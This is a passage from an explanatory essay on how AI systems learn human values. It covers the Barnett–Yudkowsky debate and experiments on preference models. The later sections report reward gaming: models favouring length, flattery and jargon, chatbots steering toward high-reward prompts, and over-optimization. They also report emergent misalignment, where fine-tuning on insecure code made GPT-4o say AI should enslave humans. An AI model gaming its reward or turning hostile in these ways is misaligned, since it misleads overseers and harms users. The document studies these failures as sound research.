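The concept of death is a good example. For most of history, a person whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, and the heart stopped too, so nobody had to choose between these signs of death. Then ventilators made it possible to keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped for good. Every earlier death fitted both "the heart has stopped" and "the brain has stopped", just as a question with one auxiliary fits both rules of grammar. People had to decide which mattered, and they did so partly by considering when doctors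 should end treatment and when surgeons could take organs for transplant.

Miles and Flint presented this as an informal argument, and Flint was still working towards a proof of related claims. The argument seems right about a learner restricted to neutral questions. A language model isn't restricted like this, because it was trained on the debates about death as well as the medical facts. It may be able to predict how people would extend a concept, but only by using what it has learned about their values, which the proposal was meant to avoid. It could also stop and ask people, provided it detects that the old concept no longer fits.

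### Complex and fragile values

Long before language models could discuss human values, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that those values are complex. In one of his essays, a person uses a wish-granting device to get their mother away from the centre of a burning building. The device moves her without regard for her safety, because the wish mentioned only distance. A better wish would have to mention her life, her health and many other things. Yudkowsky accepts that some finite description would cover every judgment a person would make, but thinks it would be long and couldn't be reduced to happiness or any other single goal.

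Yudkowsky also holds that values are fragile, meaning that a future shaped by almost the right values could be worth almost nothing. If the description left out boredom, for example, the result might be one excellent experience repeated forever. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has objected that such examples involve very particular kinds of small error. Leaving out a whole value is different from getting every value slightly wrong, as any learner would, and it isn't clear that the second kind of error would be as disastrous.

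De Font-Reaulx rejects the claim that values are irreducibly complex, but the two positions are closer than they sound. Values could be linked by reasons, as in Miriam's case, and still need a long description. Complex values may also still be learnable. Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner needs more data when the process behind the data takes longer to describe, and the internet contains a great deal of data about what people approve of.

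### The dispute over language models

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could give sensible answers to most everyday moral questions. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic, because they had considered it hard to specify a function that measures how good any outcome is. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI compared a badly specified goal to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room, and called this "pretty realistic". GPT-4 wouldn't make that mistake, and if asked whether an outcome was good, it would give roughly the answer an average person would.

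Barnett claimed that people now had a usable function for judging outcomes, which they could in principle build into another system. He did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would obviously be able to predict human judgments, and that the worry had always been about what it would pursue. On this view, the complexity of values matters because designers have to get something complicated into a machine's preferences, not just its predictions. Soares had likewise said that "the hard bit is in making it care". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language so well so early.

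Barnett has the better case on the narrower question of whether the data are too poor. A general learner trained mostly on text can judge a wide range of ordinary situations without anyone first writing a theory of human values into it. The essay *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) gives the example of a child who asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to live on. A language model correctly inferred that it should tell the child to ask their parents. Getting this right requires knowing about dogs, death, white lies and who should break bad news to a child. The essay calls alignment tractable but not solved, partly because users can still trick models into abandoning their values.

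It is harder to say whether this helps with what a system pursues. Designers could now point to human values with a short instruction, such as "ask the language model what is good". A critic of Barnett's argument answered that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas designers could build the language model into the system and give it access to every step of the system's reasoning. That difference is real, but the system would still need to be trained to act on the model's answers.

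Training might also produce a different goal that fits the same examples. As a system's model of the world improves, "do what people value" becomes easier to specify in terms of what the system already knows, but so do "do whatever gets approval" and countless other goals. The result depends on which of them the training process favours, and a better understanding of people doesn't settle that. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a similar point. The idea of free people getting what they want is certainly somewhere in the training text, but the page expresses doubt that a system will come to want things just because it has read about them.

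The two sides also disagree about how accurate the function has to be. Barnett thinks that matching an average person's judgment is enough, and that Yudkowsky asked for no more than that in his early essays. Critics answer that a much more capable system would search through far more possible outcomes than any person considers. A function that is right about nearly every outcome people can think of could still give its highest score to one they would hate.

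## Experiments on preference models outside their training data

Preference models are small versions of the function that Barnett and Yudkowsky argued about. Researchers can choose a preference model's training comparisons and the language model it starts from, then test it on prompts outside its training data. This lets them change the learner's data and its prior separately, which nobody can do with a child.

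### Fitting scores to comparisons

To turn raters' choices between two answers into scores, engineers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, a rater should pick A 88% of the time under the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and β = 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer the rater picked. Here the penalty is 0.13 if the rater picks A and 2.13 if the rater picks B, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more than an expected one.

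Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 103 and 101 also give 88%. Since raters always compare answers to the same prompt, the scores for each prompt can include an arbitrary constant that the data don't determine, as Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*. A poem that scores 5 isn't necessarily better than tax advice that scores 2. The constants do no harm while a chatbot can't influence what people ask it, but a chatbot that could might learn to steer the conversation towards prompts with high constants.

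A trained model gives each prompt a constant that the comparisons don't determine. Hasanaliyev and colleagues found that these constants are surprisingly orderly. They collected 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five chatbots, and averaged the scores that a preference model gave them. A simple linear formula could predict these averages from the prompt alone. For one preference model, it explained 46–59% of the variation on new prompts, depending on the chatbot. They speculate that preference models end up with a single scale because engineers build them from pretrained language models and train them on many prompts with few answers each.

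Engineers usually build a preference model by taking a language model already trained to predict text, making it output a single number, and fitting that number to the comparisons. The preference model starts with what the language model learned about people from the text, so its prior is learned and partly specific to values.

### The same comparisons with different starting models

Researchers can measure this prior by holding the comparisons fixed and changing the pretrained model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had preference models score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of those models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons.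 The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues tested ten leading preference models with 54 prompts of this kind. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual achievement, as in "success" or "freedom") and communion (relationships, as in "love" or "family"). Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked communion words lower. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the language models gave to these words before preference training.

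The researchers then trained their own preference models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training. With one set of 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In further experiments with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data made the final gap smaller, and about 100,000 comparisons were enough to remove most of it. But 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap between either of these models and Qwen, a third family, which leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma.

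Data weaken a prior most on the questions they address. People's choices between two answers about cooking or computer code rarely reveal anything about love and freedom, so 100,000 comparisons may contain little evidence on the subject, which would explain why the prior lasts so long. The experiment shows that developers make a choice about values when they pick a pretrained model, whether or not they intend to. It doesn't show that one family has the better values, since people also disagree about whether love or freedom matters more.

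Pretrained models also differ in how well they learn. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 language models on the same small set of comparisons. They tested the results on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs of answers on which guessing would score 50%. The best starting model did up to 14% better than a Llama model of similar size. What a model had learned between pretraining and the comparisons mattered as well:

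| Starting model (all Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretrained on text only | 93.9% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 79.1% | 72.9% |
| Meta's chatbot version | 95.3% | 68.2% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 95.3% | 70.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% | 84.2% |

Every row used the same comparisons, so the extra 20 points on safety came from what the models had learned earlier. Some of a good starting model's advantage probably comes from general ability, because RewardBench scores closely followed scores on ordinary tests of language and reasoning.

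A preference model can also favour the style of the base model it was built on. In a test from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a later benchmark, preference models ranked text written by their own base model, or by a close relative of it, slightly higher than other preference models did. The effect remained when the researchers grouped the preference models by the preference data used to train them.

### Different prompts that call for different answers

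Most benchmarks treat one answer as better for everybody. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, instead tested whether preference models can tell which answer suits a particular request. They built each of their 1,097 test items in four steps:

1. They took a prompt from an existing collection, such as one about the meaning of "armed robbery".
2. Language models wrote four answers in clearly different styles, which varied in how formal, brief, technical, objective and well organised they were.
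3. For each answer, a language model wrote a new prompt that made this answer the best of the four. A short, formal answer got a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, long-winded one got a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.
4. Language models then wrote two paraphrases of each new prompt.

Each answer is right for only one of the four prompts. A model that ignores the prompt and always prefers, say, the longer answer will therefore perform exactly at chance, getting half of the pairs right and picking the best of four answers a quarter of the time. This removes a problem with the grammar tests, where even a model that only counted words beat chance.

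Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a leading open preference model, did best on pairs:

| Task | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average | Chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Choose the right answer from two | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 70.0% | 50% |
| Choose the right answer from four | 56.1% | 45.2% | 42.0% | 53.4% | 49.2% | 25% |

These scores are well above chance but low given that each prompt describes what the person wants. Zhou and Li suggest that reasoning is hardest because mathematical proofs leave less room for differences in style, which makes the four answers harder to tell apart.

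Paraphrasing a prompt also often changed how the models ranked the answers. Skywork's model put the four answers in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt only 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, matched the Skywork model's accuracy when asked to rank all four answers at once, but gave the same order only 16% of the time. This measure is strict, because swapping the two worst answers counts as a change. Still, a model that has learned what a person wants shouldn't change its ranking much when the person rewords the prompt.

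The way Zhou and Li built their test determines the right answers, while most benchmarks use human raters' judgments. In either case, a high score shows that a preference model's choices match the answer key on new prompts. It can't show that the model has recovered people's values in situations that no rater has judged, because those situations have no answer key. The models that preferred love and those that preferred freedom were all among the leaders on RewardBench, so models with different values could score well on that benchmark. RMGAP is also about style rather than values in the usual sense, and language models wrote nearly all of its text.

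### Learning a new person's preferences

People disagree about which answers are good, and a preference model must often predict the preferences of people who weren't among its raters. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, trained a preference model to adapt quickly to such people. They gave it two basic scoring rules and represented each person by a weight on each rule. The model starts with the same weights for everyone and adjusts them using a few of the person's comparisons. During training, the researchers changed the starting weights and the rules so that a single adjustment would help as much as possible. McCoy and Griffiths used a similar method to prepare a network for learning new languages.

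The improvement was small. On a collection of conversations with 1,287 people, who contributed about six each, the method predicted 65.2% of new people's choices, compared with 64.2% for a model that treated everyone alike. On a collection of comparisons between summaries, with 50 examples from each new person, the scores were 69.6% and 67.8%.

An average can also hide people whom the model gets badly wrong. For the tenth of people it predicted worst in the first collection, its accuracy was about 38%, well below a coin toss. Some of this is a selection effect. With only a few test comparisons per person, the model will do badly on some people by chance, even if everyone is equally predictable. But these people might want something that the two rules can't express.

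More comparisons would help a model learn one person's preferences, but they don't solve the problem of mixing comparisons from many anonymous people. Suppose 70% of raters think answer A is better than B by 1 point, and the other 30% think B is better by 5 points. On average, B is better by 0.8 points. But under the Bradley-Terry model, people in the first group choose A 73% of the time and people in the second group less than 1% of the time. Altogether, raters choose A about 51% of the time, so the preference model will score it slightly higher than B.

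If every rater thought A was better by 0.05 points, A would also win 51% of the time. With one anonymous choice per rater, researchers could not tell the two populations apart, however many choices they collected. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that recording how long people take to choose can solve this problem.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, a person's evidence wanders randomly but drifts towards the better option, and the person chooses when it reaches a fixed threshold on either side. The drift is faster when one option is much better. If we ignore response times, the model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley-Terry. With the threshold set so that the two models match here, someone who sees a difference of 5 points takes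 less than half as long, on average, as someone who sees a difference of 1 point. Fast choices for B and slow choices for A would therefore show that the minority cares more.

Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and average the results. They prove that this average approaches the population's true average preference, even if each rater makes only one choice. The threshold doesn't have to be known in advance, because they can estimate it from the same response times. On simulated choices and on real decisions between money now and money later, the method did about as well as one given the threshold, while a method that used only choices stayed biased even with more data.

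The new kind of data solves the identifiability problem, but the main result assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If thresholds differ, a careful rater who checks every answer twice would appear to have weak preferences, and an impatient rater would appear to have strong ones. Reading time causes a similar problem when the answers are long, although the researchers propose adjustments for both. Adding up different people's preferences on a single scale and treating the average as what a machine should pursue also involves a normative assumption.

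In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) used response times to adapt a preference model to new people from examples in the prompt, without further training. They say this adaptation is impossible from choices alone, but their theorem covers only a simplified one-layer network. If one person makes enough noisy choices, an observer who knows β can infer how strong that person's preferences are from how often they choose each option, as with Ben's anchovies. The simplified network can't do this for everyone because it averages the choices and applies the same linear formula to each person.

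The experiments used GPT-2 as well. In one, people chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. There were 42 participants, and the researchers kept a small group out of training to serve as a new type of person. The model predicted the new group's choices as follows:

| Comparisons shown to the model | Choices only | Choices and response times |
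|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Going from 8 to 16 comparisons raised accuracy by almost four points when the data included response times, but hardly helped with choices only. In a simulation where the new people differed sharply from those in training, adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69% to 88%. For people who resembled the training group, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 93% to 91%.

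### When the model learns the wrong rule

Preference models have learned to reward length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots with a reward for length alone. This produced most of the improvement in ratings that came from training with real preference models.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how preference models respond to five cues: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one cue. The models favoured the answer with more of the cue in over 60% of pairs, and disagreed with people about 40% of the time. After further training on pairs in which the answer with the cue was labelled as worse, the disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

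Researchers call the general problem causal confusion. The model learns to reward something that merely accompanies what people want. Tien, He and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it in simulated robots. Some learned rewards correctly predicted nearly all the held-out comparisons, but robots that maximised them did the task badly. The robots moved into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. Irrelevant features, mistakes by raters and missing information all made this more likely.

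A preference model can pass a test and still fail in use. Suppose a model is right about 999 out of every 1,000 draft answers but gives the remaining one, a terrible draft, the highest score of all. Only 0.2% of random pairs will include a terrible draft, so the model will do almost perfectly on a test that compares pairs of drafts. But if a chatbot writes four drafts and submits the one with the highest score, it will submit a terrible one 0.4% of the time. If it writes 1,000 drafts, it will do so 63% of the time.

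Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, called over-optimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large preference model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate its choices. As a chatbot was optimized further for a smaller model's score, the score it received from the large model rose at first and then fell. The fall was less severe when the imitating models were larger or trained on more data.

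Later researchers tried to make preference models more reliable on unfamiliar answers. A 2024 method keeps the part of the language model that predicts text and penalises training that damages it. Christian and colleagues found that models built this way still had a striking gap between love and freedom after more than 630,000 comparisons. They suggest the method may preserve the pretrained model's values along with its abilities, although they haven't tested this directly. A stronger prior may therefore protect a preference model from some mistakes while making others harder to correct.

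Sometimes the unintended rule is much broader than the intended one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, writing for example that AI should enslave humans. The training examples fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "be the kind of assistant that harms people".

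When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the model did not become hostile in general. The code was the same, but providing it was now helpful, so the examples no longer fitted the broader rule. This suggests that the model generalised from the apparent reason for the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. If so, developers could use reasons to get the generalisation they want.

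### Teaching reasons as well as examples

An experiment described on Anthropic's alignment blog tested this idea using preferences about cheese. The researchers trained two copies of a language model on different documents. One set of documents explained the preferences as a result of valuing affordability, and the other explained them as a result of pro-American values. The researchers then trained both copies on identical examples of the preferences, and each copy generalised towards the value in its own documents.

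This experiment is close to an ideal test of a poverty of the stimulus argument, because the examples were consistent with both values and the researchers controlled what the model had seen beforehand. The model's prior determined what it learned from the examples. That prior was specific to values, but the model had learned it from text.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports on a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which models that first read explanations of their intended values followed them significantly better, even in situations their training had not covered. The researchers argue that because examples don't explain why a model should act a certain way, it can learn the pattern without the principle behind it. The method is meant for documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution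 and OpenAI's Model Spec.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in a separate post on training Claude. Some training reduced how often Claude took harmful actions in one kind of test, but didn't improve its results in automated audits that the training hadn't targeted. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Training on material that looked nothing like the tests worked better. This material included documents about Claude's constitution, fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably, and conversations in which Claude advises someone facing an ethical problem. The best methods taught Claude to explain why some actions are better than others, or gave it a fuller description of its character.

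Giving a reason for a choice helps because it rules out rival explanations. "We chose this cheese because it was cheap" rules out patriotism as the motive. Separating the two motives by example would require a cheap foreign cheese or an expensive American one. But reasons can be ambiguous too. A model can learn to value affordability without learning whether it matters more than, say, animal welfare. Anthropic's audits measure behaviour, so they can't by themselves establish that a model acts well for the reasons it has learned to give.

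In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its guidance around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. The company argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover the situation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully follow the new version. The company is exploring new training methods to help models internalise the principles, but has not yet shown how well these methods work.

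Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the Model Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations lead to the same response. Such examples have the same weakness as "Is the man happy?", which both rules for forming questions produce. To teach a model which consideration should take priority, OpenAI would need examples in which they conflict. People are more likely to disagree about those cases, so somebody at the company would have to decide the right answer before a model could learn it.
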